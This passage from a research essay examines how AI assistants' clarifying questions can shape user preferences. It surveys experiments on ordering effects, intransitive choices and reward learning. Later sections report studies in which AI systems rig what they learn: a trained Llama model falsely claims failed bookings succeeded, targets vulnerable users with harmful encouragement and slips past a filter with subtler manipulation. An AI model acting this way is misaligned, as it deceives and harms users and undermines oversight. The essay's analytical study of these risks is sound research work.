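Without the hidden target, the same reward would count a preference that the assistant had created exactly as much as one it had discovered. For example, a writer might want a poem about an animal but have no particular one in mind. In the simulator, her tree might lead to a cat, so an assistant that proposes a cat earns a point, and one that proposes a heron makes some progress at best. A real writer with no such tree might be happy with either, and whichever animal she accepted would become a new, specific requirement and earn the assistant a point.

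The expected reward for a suggestion would then be the probability that she accepts it. Training would favor the suggestions people accept most readily, and it would favor making more of them, including on points that she, like one of Bratman's planners, was sensibly leaving open. If people agree more often with a confident proposal than with a balanced list, the assistant would learn to suggest herons confidently.

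Kim and colleagues did not train their models this way. Because every simulated user had a tree, the models could gain nothing by talking users into something else. They learned to guess the kinds of requirements that existing stories, articles and drawings satisfy. But when a real user has no direction, she could adopt the same guesses as her intentions, and they would tend to be conventional. Some participants did find the model's options "a bit standardised".

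Others said the model "knew my needs" or "anticipated what I was thinking". People might say the same about an idea it had just given them, much as people in the choice blindness experiments explained choices they hadn't made. Kim and colleagues also found reversals, such as a switch from free verse to rhyme, in only 4 of the 75 conversations. This supports their assumption that people rarely abandon a requirement within a session, but a planted preference could be just as stable. The people who priced unpleasant noises, for example, stayed close to an arbitrary first number for nine rounds.

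Other simulators have related problems. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes giving each simulated user a goal that a language model summarized from a real conversation. If the real person formed that goal halfway through, perhaps because of something the assistant said, the simulated user still has it from the first message. *MIMESIS* (2026) comes closer to real behavior by training simulated customers to withhold information and gradually shift their demands. But the training setup selects each customer's behavior, so a shift in demands is not evidence of how the assistant's words affected the customer.

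Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that this problem arises whenever an AI system is tested only on whether it satisfies the preferences people express, because both a system that respects people's choices and one that shapes what they want can pass. Under one of the extra tests they propose, reflective endorsement, a system fails if the person would reject what happened, judging by the preferences she has at the end. This test would catch an assistant that put Ana in a fund she came to hate, but not one that had changed her preferences to suit the fund. Kanwal and Tran also propose a separate limit on manipulation.

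### Teaching and choosing

Defenders of this kind of help can reply that teaching someone about her options is different from choosing for her. *Improving Preference Assessment* (Carlson and Bond, 2006) provides some experimental support for the distinction. Carlson and Bond asked 68 students to choose between a cheap backpack and a more comfortable one, on pages that also showed pictures of dollar bills, to bring price to mind, or clouds, to suggest comfort. Among students who had read only a general description of each feature, 46.7 percent chose the cheap backpack if they saw dollar bills and 11.1 percent if they saw clouds. The dollar bills didn't make the cheap backpack more popular among students who had first read lists of the forms each feature could take, such as canvas, nylon or rubber for the material. In further experiments, similar lists weakened the effects of framing and of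 adding a decoy option, and students who wrote their own lists were also less affected by context.

Learning what is possible therefore seems to protect people from the irrelevant cues that steering exploits. But the text that Carlson and Bond used favored the more comfortable backpack by mentioning that exposed stitches can chafe and that thick padding protects the body. Of the students who read it and then saw pictures of dollar bills, only 7.1 percent chose the cheap backpack. The groups were small enough for this to be partly chance, but the text may have replaced the pictures' influence with its own.

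The reply is strongest for facts that Ana can check and use to challenge the assistant. A two-year deposit locks her money away whatever she prefers, and learning this may lead her to reject the assistant's recommendation. The reply is weaker for the choice of which facts to explain. The clothes in COSHOP have up to 77 features, which is too many to explain, so the assistant has to select. If it explains inflation to Ana before it explains market crashes, query theory predicts that she will think of more reasons to buy shares. Examples are even harder to defend as pure teaching, because a sample portfolio combines many choices. Ana may react to its risk and accept its fees and its oil companies without noticing that she had a choice about them.

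### Interviews about social media feeds

In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of help on 400 people who had no assigned target. The participants designed feeds of posts from Bluesky, a social network that lets users create their own feeds. Everyone first described a feed in their own words. Half then had an interview with a language model, which asked what the feed was for, which topics belonged in it, and what tone and other qualities the posts should have. Many of the questions included examples. The other half wrote a second description, with written instructions to consider similar points. Each participant then rated posts from both of their feeds, shown in random order.

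Of the people who had an interview, 48 percent preferred the feed it produced, 29 percent preferred the feed from their first description, and 23 percent had no preference. They liked 56 percent of the posts in the interview feed and 50 percent of those in the other feed. Among people who had only written instructions, 33 percent preferred their second feed and 28 percent their first, so the interview itself seems to have helped.

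In some cases, the interview clearly uncovered an existing preference. One participant had asked for sports news in general, and told the interviewer that this meant the NFL, NBA, MLB and UFC. They disliked the first feed because most of it was about soccer. Other cases are harder to interpret, because participants often repeated the interviewer's suggestions, and some copied and pasted them. They may only have been saving typing, or they may have had no view until they read the suggestion. Popowski and colleagues accept that "suggestions influence the preferences that emerge", and they advise designers to present suggestions as provisional and to let people revise their answers after seeing examples. They also found that people sometimes answered questions they didn't care much about, which can lead a system to give weak preferences too much weight. One participant called the interview feed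 "extremely repetitive".

The interview may also have changed how people judged posts. All participants first described the feed they wanted, and those who were then interviewed rated the feed built from that first description lower than the other group rated theirs. Popowski and colleagues suggest that the interview made people more exacting about what they wanted to see, a kind of change that Li and colleagues looked for in their GATE interviews and didn't find. But the first feed may just have looked worse next to a better one. The study lasted a single session, and the researchers did not vary the interviewer's suggestions at random, so these participants might have been just as pleased with feeds built from different suggestions.

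## Asking people to settle their own contradictions

Ana may instead have a clear answer to every question but be unable to act on all her answers. Suppose her preferences form the circle described earlier: shares over savings because of inflation, savings over bonds because the balance never falls, and bonds over shares because bonds swing less.

If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, an AI system could point out the contradiction and ask her to resolve it. One participant in an online discussion about training AI systems on human judgments recommended this over having the system look for a clever way around the contradiction. Asking her has the same appeal as clarifying questions in general, but how she resolves the contradiction can depend heavily on how the assistant presents it.

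### How the order picks the winner

If the assistant asks Ana about one pair and then compares her choice with the remaining option, it can start with any of three pairs.

| First question | Her answer | Second question | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares or savings? | Shares | Shares or bonds? | Bonds |
| Savings or bonds? | Savings | Savings or shares? | Shares |
| Bonds or shares? | Bonds | Bonds or savings? | Savings |

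The option missing from the first question always wins, even though Ana answers honestly every time and never changes her mind. An assistant that wanted her to buy bonds would only have to leave them out of the first question. But an assistant with no such aim would also have to choose which options to ask about first, and would decide the result by accident.

Her two answers would not reveal the problem either. In the first row, she prefers shares to savings and bonds to shares, which fits a consistent ranking of bonds, then shares, then savings. The contradiction appears only if the assistant also asks her to compare savings and bonds. An assistant that assumes her preferences are consistent would infer the answer from the first two, so its value-of-information calculation would give that question no value. The number of pairs also grows quickly as the list gets longer. With ten funds,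 the assistant could find a winner in nine questions but would need 45 to check every pair.

Acting on each answer as it comes would be worse. The assistant could move her money from savings to shares, then to bonds, then back to savings, and she would approve every step while paying the fees.

### Seeing the whole circle

A defender of the proposal can reply that it never involved walking Ana through pairs. The assistant should show her all three answers together and ask what she wants to do about them. Then the order of the questions doesn't determine the result, and she learns the useful fact that her answers can't all guide one purchase.

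She still has to take back at least one answer, and her top choice depends on which. If she decides inflation is no reason to prefer shares to savings, savings ranks first. If she decides a steady balance is no reason to prefer savings to bonds, bonds rank first. If she decides smaller swings are no reason to prefer bonds to shares, shares rank first.

Seeing the circle may help her make this decision well. Two of her three reasons are about safety, and on safety alone she would rank savings first, bonds second and shares last. She thought about inflation in only one of the comparisons. If she had also thought about it when comparing savings with bonds, she might have preferred bonds. She would have had trouble noticing this while comparing one pair at a time.

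The assistant still has some influence because it has to word the display. It might ask whether inflation really worries her that much, or whether she could get used to swings in share prices. Each question encourages her to take back a different answer, and query theory predicts that she will examine most fully whichever reason she considers first. This influence is weaker than choosing the winner through the order of the pairs, but she would find it harder to detect.

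In the online discussion, the person who had raised the problem replied that a contradiction may become apparent only after the system has learned from the earlier answers. If the latest answer is the right one, the earlier ones should be revised, but undoing what a large model has learned from them is difficult. Ana's assistant would have a similar problem if it had already bought a fund with a penalty for early withdrawal.

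### What a circle can mean

Asking Ana to resolve a contradiction assumes that she has conflicting preferences, but her answers could form a circle even if she had no preferences. Three questions with two options each have eight possible sets of answers, and two of those are circles, so if she tapped at random she would seem to contradict herself a quarter of the time. If the assistant then asked her to resolve the contradiction, she would probably construct a preference, under the added pressure of not wanting to look confused.

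At the other extreme, she may have a good reason for all three answers. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three lotteries whose payouts all depend on a single draw.

| | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| Second lottery | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| Third lottery | €9 | €9 | €9 |

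Someone who hates to find out that she would have done much better with the other option might choose among three lotteries like this. She picks the second over the first, because the first might leave her with €5 when she could have had €14. She picks the third over the second, because the second might leave her with €3 when she could have had €9. But she picks the first over the third, because the third might leave her with €9 when she could have had €24. In an earlier experiment with the same structure and different stakes, 21 of 100 people made these three choices.

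Economists disagree about whether it is rational to avoid regret. If it is, this person has made no mistake, because how she feels about a lottery depends on what she turned down to get it. Her answers about pairs also don't show what she would choose from all three, since she would then be turning down two lotteries. Showing her the full set would give her a new choice, and her answer would not necessarily correct the old ones.

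### Do people want to be consistent?

Ana's answers break a principle economists call transitivity, under which someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether people regard breaking such principles as a mistake. They first asked 110 people, mostly students, whether they wanted various rules to make choices for them. One randomly drawn decision determined each person's pay, so handing a choice to a rule could cost them money. Eighty-three percent accepted transitivity. To check that people weren't accepting whatever they saw, the researchers also offered the opposite of each rule. Only 11 percent accepted the opposite of transitivity, under which someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer C to A.

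The participants then chose between lotteries, and 43 percent of those who had accepted transitivity broke it at least once. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them the rule beside the choices that broke it. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or change nothing. They changed their choices to fit transitivity in 66 percent of the 41 cases and dropped the rule in 5 percent. People who had accepted the circular rule broke it in 22 cases. They never changed their choices to fit it, and they dropped it in half of the cases.

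This is good evidence that people were not simply deferring to what was on the screen, at least for transitivity. The results for other principles are less reassuring. In a follow-up with 500 people online, Nielsen and Rehbeck tested a harder rule, roughly that mixing the same third lottery into two options shouldn't change which one a person prefers. People who had accepted this rule changed their choices to fit it in 31 percent of cases, and people who had accepted its opposite changed theirs to fit that equally often. Many of them may have been deferring to a rule they didn't fully understand.

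Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed the original data one principle at a time. People corrected their choices significantly more often to fit a principle than to fit its opposite for only two of the six principles. One was transitivity, and the other was that someone who picks an option from three should still pick it when one of the others is removed. They repeated the experiment for the second principle with 451 new participants, who corrected 21 percent of their violations on average, compared with 7 percent for its opposite. They did not repeat it for transitivity, so that result still rests on a small number of cases.

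Bayle and colleagues also noticed that, in two of the three sets of lotteries used to test transitivity, one lottery was probably much better than the others. Anyone whose choices formed a circle in those sets had most likely stopped paying attention, and people readily correct a lapse once they see it. Ana's circle is different, because each of her three options has something that another lacks.

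Herweg and colleagues designed their own experiment for cases more like hers. They used lotteries in which a wish to avoid regret could justify a circle, left out the absurd opposite rules, and called each principle a "choice assistant" instead of a rule. They also let all 237 participants reconsider their choices, whether or not they had wanted the principle to choose for them. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person corrected it and ended up wanting the principle, and as intentional if she kept her choices and ended up rejecting the principle. Of the transitivity violations in these two groups, 73 percent were intentional. When they counted only people who had wanted the principle from the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck had done, the figure fell to 43 percent.

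Some of the supposedly intentional violators may just have been tired, since a person who never wanted the principle and clicked through the last stage without reading would be counted in that group. Still, the two experiments suggest that people's willingness to treat a contradiction as an error depends on the options they face and on how the researcher presents it. If an assistant tells Ana that her answers contain a mistake, it assumes the contradiction is an error before she has decided whether it is.

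### Ranking the options afresh

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, came closest to testing the proposal from the online discussion. They had 596 Cornell students make imaginary choices among five plans for their retirement money, comparing every pair of plans in three formats. After making all their choices, the students could reconsider pairs of answers that didn't match across formats. Then, for each circle in a student's answers, a screen listed the plans involved and explained that the researchers couldn't work out how to rank them. The student could rank them or tick a box marked "I do not want to rank these options!"

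The researchers took care not to make circular preferences look foolish. Before the students made any choices, the researchers described a game show winner who prefers the first of three prizes to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. More than half the students said they could imagine feeling that way.

Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students came back for a second session. Across both sessions, these students ranked the plans in 73 percent of the cases where their choices had been circular. When they declined to rank them, they said 46 percent of the time that they didn't know which plan they preferred, and 15 percent of the time that the plans were equally good. So most refusals did not come from indifference, and an assistant that picked any option after Ana refused would often be wrong to assume that she didn't mind.

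The rankings didn't last very well. The students averaged 1.1 circles out of a possible three at the start of the first session and 0.1 at the end. In the second session, they started at 0.8 and ended at 0.2. Four fifths of them saw different sums of money the second time, so some of the new circles may have come from comparisons that were hard in a new way. But if they had discovered a general attitude to risk in the first session, it should have helped them more in the second.

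There is some evidence that the students were discovering something. Agreement between the two sessions rose from 68 percent for their original answers to 72 percent for the tidied ones, a small but statistically solid improvement. Agreement would not have risen if students had tidied up their answers in whatever way was easiest.

Besides circles, Benjamin and colleagues showed students pairs of answers that differed only because the same choice had appeared in two formats. Students revised these toward consistency 46 percent of the time. When shown pairs that already agreed, they changed something only 2 percent of the time, so an invitation to reconsider was not enough by itself to make them change. When asked why they had revised an inconsistent pair, they said 46 percent of the time that they had made a mistake at first, and 38 percent of the time they chose the explanation "Answering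 all of these questions made me change what I want."

The researchers take this second explanation as a sign that deliberation helped the students understand their preferences. Taken literally, the explanation describes a preference that the questions helped create. Students said only 1 percent of the time that they had revised to please the experimenters, but people may not notice or admit such a motive.

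Resolving their contradictions also made the students' hypothetical purchases riskier on average. Benjamin and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which the students had been fairly tolerant of risk from the start and had made some cautious choices by mistake. The revisions brought the students closer to what they wanted if that model is right, but otherwise the procedure itself may have moved them toward risk.

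The experiments suggest that some contradictions are slips, which people are glad to correct, and that others reflect a real conflict or no preference. A more direct test for a conflict like Ana's would be to find many people with the same circle, draw different people's attention to different answers, and see whether they all arrived at the same ranking. If they did, they would probably have held that ranking already.

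### Values with gaps in them

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, thinks it is often a mistake to look for what people wanted all along. In *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, he discusses the Americans whose views on communist reporters depended on which question came first. Some of them presumably had firm views. Most, he suggests, were mildly attached to both press freedom and their country, and the first question brought one of these attachments to mind. Their values were underdefined, meaning that nothing about them settled the answer. He compares asking for their real view to asking whether Argentina really won the 1986 World Cup. People can agree on everything that happened, including the goal Diego Maradona scored with his hand, and still disagree about what counts as "really" winning.

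If Armstrong is right, somebody has to decide how to fill the gap, and that decision also depends on values. His example is a person who wants different things when drunk and when sober. One could give the drunk preferences some weight, but whoever decides this will probably be sober. Similarly, an assistant could follow Ana's latest answer, the answer she gives when calm, or the one she holds most strongly, and each policy favors a different version of her. Asking her to choose the policy may not help much. Armstrong expects people's opinions about such methods to change even more easily than their opinions about the matter itself, because few people have thought about the methods.

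Simonson's work on inherent preferences suggests a limit to this argument. If Ana already has a tolerance for loss that only experience can reveal, her values are more complete than her answers suggest.

Armstrong has also proposed a way to study these gaps without widening them. It uses one-step hypotheticals, which are short imagined events, such as a question from a friend or an email, that would make a person think about something and judge it. The AI would estimate how she would react to a vast number of these events, treating each as if it came first. Since nobody asks her anything, her answer to one question can't affect her answer to another.

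Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, imagines a person deciding how much to pay for a small violin. Her hypothetical prices vary widely between morning, midday and evening, and also depend on whether the seller mentions, truthfully, that the violin is handmade. An obvious solution is to take the average, about 5.5, but the AI could instead give the evening prices more weight, because there are fewer of them, or ask which time of day represents her best. It could also try to find out whether she truly values handmade things or just likes the word for a moment. Her own views would help settle these questions.

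For Ana, the method would show that each of the three options wins under one order of questions. This would help the assistant see that the result of a single run is arbitrary, though the assistant still would not know what to buy. Prices can be averaged, but Ana's preferences form a circle in which each option wins one comparison and loses one, so counting wins produces a tie. The assistant could break the tie by dropping her weakest preference. It would first need to know how strong each preference is, and answers to questions that ask for an amount are among the most sensitive to wording.

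The method also relies on predicting answers that the assistant can't check. Armstrong concedes that, in practice, it could ask one or two real questions about the violin before the person's attitude changed and her later answers became tainted. A reader of his post pointed out that people usually think an opinion improves with reflection, so the first answers may be the tainted ones. Armstrong prefers first reactions because they give the AI less opportunity to change the person, but they also leave out whatever she would have worked out for herself.

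### When a sincere answer makes an intention

Several philosophers have argued that people can fill such gaps by answering a question, and that the answer can be fully theirs even though it didn't exist before the question. Each philosopher sets conditions for this, and a panel of buttons meets some conditions more easily than others.

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor holds that people are partly made up of their interpretations of themselves. *What is human agency?* (1985) distinguishes between weighing desires by their strength and judging them by the kind of person who would have them. For example, a man who overeats may see his problem as a poor trade of future health for present pleasure, or he may see it as undignified. Moving from one description to the other changes what he feels and wants. The new desire wasn't fully formed before he found the words for it. But he can't choose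 just any description, because some would distort the vague sense he already has of what matters to him.

On this view, Ana's answer is her own if she recognizes herself in it and remains willing to find better words. The words may come from someone else, since people learn to describe themselves by talking with others. The participants who pasted an interviewer's suggestions into their plans for a social media feed may therefore have found an accurate description of what they cared about. A choice between growth, income and quick access gives Ana much less help in describing what she cares about, because all three options describe the money by what it will yield. She may care that her aunt saved it over forty years and would have hated to see it gambled. She could type that into an "Other" box, but only if she had already put it into words.

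In *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), the American philosopher Henry Richardson argues that people can reason about what to aim for, and not only about how to get it, by making vague aims more specific. Ana's aim of investing "sensibly" might become investing for retirement without ever having to sell at a loss to pay the rent. The new aim doesn't follow logically from the original, and she need not have had it in mind. It is reasonable if it fits better with everything else she cares about, and she may revise those other commitments as well.

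Specification can also remove a conflict without making her decide which side matters more. If "safe" means she can always cover six months of rent, she might keep 5,000 in the savings account and put 15,000 in shares. Her reasons for caution and for growth would then apply to different parts of the money. The three pairwise questions could not have led her to this split, because they only compared options that put the whole sum in one place.

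By Richardson's condition, then, Ana's answer is her own if she has tested whether the new aim fits her other aims and can endorse the result. A short list could help if it offered specific plans like the one above. But if the assistant uses the list to ask what matters most, she has to rank her aims before she has specified them. And if the assistant writes the plans, it also does most of the reasoning, so she would need enough time and information to notice if a plan conflicts with something the assistant doesn't know about.

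Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, studies choices that such reasoning can't settle. She argues that the options in a hard choice are "on a par", which means that they are comparable but too different in kind for either to be better, and yet they aren't equally good. If two funds were equally good for Ana, a slightly lower fee on one would make it better, but if they are on a par, the lower fee may leave the choice as hard as before.

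Chang thinks people can then create a new reason by making a commitment. Someone who commits to a partner makes that partner's needs a new reason for her to act, and Ana could likewise commit to being a person who puts security first. Critics doubt that an act of will can create a reason, since the person could presumably cancel it just as easily. Chang contrasts commitment with drifting, in which a person lets circumstances decide. According to Philosophy Break's *Ruth Chang on Making Difficult Life Decisions*, she regards drifting for a while as normal and necessary, but thinks people who drift through every major decision never stand for anything. A post from the Uehiro Oxford Institute applies her view to medical treatment for children and argues that it still makes sense to deliberate and choose actively when the options are on a par.

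Ana can commit herself by picking from a short list, just as people commit themselves with a brief wedding vow. But the assistant can't tell from a tap whether she has committed herself or drifted to the button marked "Recommended", and it will record the same preference either way. For a decision as important as her savings, Chang's account requires Ana to know enough about the funds to see that neither is better for her, because committing herself to a worse fund wouldn't make it a good one. The assistant also has to give her a way to say that neither is better. Most panels don't have a button for this, so a person whose options are on a par has to pick one each time, and after three such picks the assistant may tell her that she has contradicted herself.

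## When the assistant gains from one answer over another

So far, when an assistant influenced Ana's answer, it mostly did so by accident, because it had to choose what to ask about first and how to word it. It has a reason to influence her when it gains more from one answer than another. A company can create that reason deliberately, for example by taking commission on some funds. It can also arise without any commercial motive, if developers score the assistant on how well it satisfies the answer it gets and some answers are easier to satisfy.

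Stuart Armstrong's "Cake or Death" example takes this to an extreme. An AI doesn't know whether people value cake or death, so it plans to ask them. A dull question would get the answer "cake", but a sufficiently seductive one would get "death". If the AI assumes that people are rational, it can explain both answers by concluding that people value cake in worlds where they have heard the dull question and death in worlds where they have heard the seductive one. No observation will refute this theory, because it predicts every answer correctly. If death is easier to provide than cake, the AI asks the seductive question and starts killing people, believing that this is what they want.

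Armstrong argues that treating the AI's questions as a special case wouldn't help. A spoken question is also a vibration in the air, and people's values could depend on the vibration as much as on anything else. The AI would have to know that people are irrational in this way and have some principle for deciding how to ask.

### A child asks one parent

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) models this worry mathematically. In its example, a child can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor, so it asks one parent and adopts whichever career that parent names. Success comes more easily in banking, so the child gets a reward of 10 if its goal becomes banking and 1 if it becomes medicine. The kind of learning involved depends on what the child expects its parents to say.

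Suppose the parents always agree, and they are equally likely to favor either career. Then there is a fact to find out, and asking either parent reveals it. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process uninfluenceable, because the correct goal depends only on the world and the child's actions can do no more than uncover it. In symbols,

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

Here R is a possible goal, h is everything the child has done and seen, and the sum runs over the possible worlds μ. Each world fixes the probability of each goal, so the child learns about its goal only by learning which world it is in.

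Now suppose each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. Whichever parent the child asks, it has an even chance of each career and expects to earn 5.5. This process is unriggable, meaning that no action changes the goal the learner expects to end up with on average. But it is not uninfluenceable. In a quarter of cases, the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". The child then becomes a banker if it asks her and a doctor if it asks him, so nothing about the world settles the right career in advance.

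Finally, suppose the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father will say "doctor". It asks its mother and earns 10. This process is riggable because the child's actions change, on average, what it learns about its goal. Armstrong and colleagues remark that this is hardly learning, since the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask.

Two wordings of one question can serve the same role as the two parents. An assistant might ask Ana how she would feel about missing years of growth or about watching her savings shrink. Suppose it scores 10 with clients who ask for growth and 1 with clients who ask for safety, perhaps because cautious clients complain more. If Ana has a settled preference, she gives the same answer to both wordings, and the assistant gains nothing by choosing between them. If the wording affects her answer in a direction the assistant can't predict, it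 still gains nothing on average, although its choice may decide what she ends up owning. But if it knows that she will answer "growth" when asked about missed growth and "safety" when asked about losses, it can choose her answer for her. Real assistants may be able to do this on average, since listing the adventurous options first predictably raised clients' risk scores in the robo-advisor trial.

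A riggable process can also lead to behavior that is bad by every standard the learner might adopt. If the child loses 1 point for asking its mother, whatever its career, it will still ask her, because 9 is more than 1. Yet asking the father would have been a point better for either a future banker or a future doctor.

Armstrong and colleagues trained simple agents to play the child on a small grid, where money stood for banking and a stethoscope for medicine. Each step lowered the score by 0.1. An agent that knew its mother would say "banker" still asked her before collecting the money, because banking became its goal only once she had said it. It scored 9.5, although going straight to the money would have scored 9.9. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent asked neither. Each career counted as half right until it asked, so it took the money for a nominal score of 4.9. Under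 the goal either parent would have given it, the score would have been −0.1.

An assistant could ask Ana a question whose answer it can already predict, to have "growth" on record. Or it might skip a question because her honest answer would be inconvenient, and carry on with a default. The skipped question would be much harder for her to notice.

### Steering that leaves the average alone

Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts an outcome that is certain to be worse for every goal it might have. The agent can still manipulate what it learns. In their chess example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the goals, so that it will play white but aim for black to win, or the reverse. Each goal has a probability of one half whether or not the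 agent swaps them, so the process is unriggable. The agent swaps them anyway, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

An assistant with many clients could do something similar. Suppose half of them hold shares and half hold savings, and the assistant must choose one question for everybody before looking at any accounts. They all want to switch if it asks what would suit them best, but they all say yes if it asks whether they are happy to leave things as they are. The second question leaves the assistant with no work to do, and the totals don't reveal any steering because half the clients want shares either way.

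Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to tie the goal to an answer that the agent can't affect. They compare three instructions about a note in an envelope. If the agent must pursue the goal that somebody wrote there an hour ago, it can't influence that goal. If it must pursue whatever goal the envelope contains in an hour, it can write the note itself. If it must pursue the goal that somebody would have written had the agent been switched off, it gains nothing by writing its own note.

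In the grid experiment, the counterfactual agent's goal was whatever the mother would say if the agent walked straight to her. It neither asked the pointless question nor stayed silent when silence was convenient. The researchers judged every agent by the mother's answer, so this agent succeeded partly by definition. Someone other than the agent still had to decide to count the mother's answer rather than the father's.

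For Ana, a developer could fix one standard question and have the assistant act on how she would have answered it. The assistant would then gain nothing by rewording the question. If she has no preference, her answer would still be arbitrary, but the assistant wouldn't have chosen it. The assistant would often have to predict that answer, though, and could check its prediction only by asking her. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers would have to settle a great deal in advance.

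### The objection from expected evidence

In an online discussion of Armstrong's work, one participant objected that a properly designed system could never plan to steer. The objection rests on a rule of probability:

Σ P(y) · P(growth | y) = P(growth)

The sum runs over the possible answers y. If the assistant now thinks there is an even chance that Ana wants growth, then its beliefs after her answer must also average one half. If it knows that everybody will answer "growth" to a question, its belief stays at one half after the answer, and the question has no value of information. So the assistant can't expect any series of questions to move its beliefs in a direction it chooses.

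Armstrong replied that this is what he means by an unriggable process. The rule holds for a system that treats an answer as evidence about something else, but not for one whose designers have made the answer itself the goal, for example by instructing it to do whatever the user selects. Designers therefore have to build in the property that the objection describes, and the chess example shows that this property isn't enough.

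The rule also protects Ana only if the assistant correctly understands how people respond to each wording. An assistant that assumes people answer every wording honestly will take her "growth" as good evidence, even if almost everyone says "growth" to that question. It expects no shift in its beliefs, but they will shift in the same direction with client after client. The participant who raised the objection accepted that the hard part is keeping an AI from becoming confident of something wildly wrong about what people want.

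### When the person's standards change

In the parent example, the answer fixes the goal permanently. Over months of use, an assistant may also change the standards by which a person judges it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask what an AI should aim for when this can happen. In their model, a person's cognitive state θ covers her beliefs, emotions and preferences. The reward for an action, R_θ, depends on θ, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the world.

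Carroll and colleagues' simplest example is Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. He rates seeing one at −100 at first, and at +100 once he has become a believer. An AI that adds up his ratings as they come in loses 100 at the first step and gains 100 at each later one, so over three or more steps it gets the highest total by converting him. Most people would object to this, but the ratings alone don't explain why, because the same mathematics can, as the paper points out, describe influence that seems desirable. For example, a nervous saver might hate her first lesson on inflation and later be glad of it.

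In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An AI that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. The researchers use such cases to test eight definitions of what an aligned AI should maximize.

| Definition | Whose judgment counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | The AI gains by making her easier to please later, as with Bob |
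| Final reward | The person at the end, looking back | Any influence is acceptable if she ends up approving |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | The AI ignores later changes of mind and can make her miserable, as with Derek |
| Natural shifts | The person as she would have become without the AI | The AI can't help her improve on that course, and may still influence her |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided her preferences develop as they would have without the AI | Often the AI may do nothing |
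| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | The AI can still gain from clickbait, and it can't plan |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it, and the AI may still lead her away from it |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every state she could be in, each of which must rate the result at least as highly as inaction | Often the AI may do nothing |

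Only the constrained and unambiguous definitions protect Bob and Derek in every state, mostly by forbidding the AI to act. The proofs rely on small, invented examples, so they don't show how often each definition would fail with real people. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

A clarifying question makes the choice harder still. If Ana has no view on bonds, she has no initial preference for the assistant to respect. She might never form one without the assistant, so it can't rely on how her views would naturally develop either. That leaves her judgment at the time or afterwards, and the definitions that rely on those judgments leave the most room for influence. Carroll and colleagues think that ordinary training on human ratings resembles the final-reward definition, since people rate a reply after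 they have read it. Training that scores a clarifying question by how the rest of the conversation goes also resembles that definition, which is a risk when the question can change what the user wants.

Later papers widen the concern. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers whole populations whose values are changing, rather than a single user. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system's own objectives gradually become part of what its users want. A stored note that "Ana prefers growth" could have this effect, because every later recommendation based on it would seem to follow her wishes.

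### What models learn from satisfied users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training produces such behavior. They rewarded a small language model, Llama 3 8B, for good ratings from simulated users. Before this training, the model had almost always behaved well in their tests. In one setting, users wanted to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool always failed. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had worked, or to cast doubt on the plan, for example by asking whether the user was sure about visiting New York in such weather. This looks like a clarifying question, but it also nudges the user to replace a preference the model can't satisfy with one it can.

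In another setting, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. With a therapy chatbot, the researchers made only 2 percent of users open to manipulation. The model learned to recognize these users from hints about their character and encouraged their destructive plans, while giving everyone else sound advice. An audit that looked only at typical users would miss this. Using a second model to filter bad conversations out of the training data helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

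All the users were simulated, and the researchers admit that the feedback in the smoking scenario was unrealistic. The results show that training can produce such strategies without anyone asking for them, but not how often commercial assistants have learned them.

An assistant trained on real conversations could also learn which wordings work on which users. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) modeled a video recommender designed only to get people to finish the videos it picks. Each video appeals partly to a user's preferences and partly to weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers. When the recommender had information about both, people finished about 77 percent of its videos but would have been better off doing something else. With a recommender that always picked the video they would most enjoy, people finished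 only 46 percent but were better off for watching.

At the start, a recommender that knew only people's weaknesses did them more harm than one that knew only their preferences. This follows fairly directly from the model's assumption that people benefit only when a video suits their preferences. Still, it suggests that a log of the answers each wording tends to produce is a concern, because such a log is largely a record of people's weaknesses.

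### Assistants with something to sell

Some companies earn more from one choice than from another, whatever their training methods. *Controlling the Conversation* (Banchio, Liu and Perlroth, 2026) models an assistant with this incentive. Like Ana, the user starts with no view of the options and discovers her preferences by answering questions. Each question divides the remaining options into groups. She senses the average value of each group and picks the group with the highest average. The assistant then divides that group, and the process repeats until one option remains.

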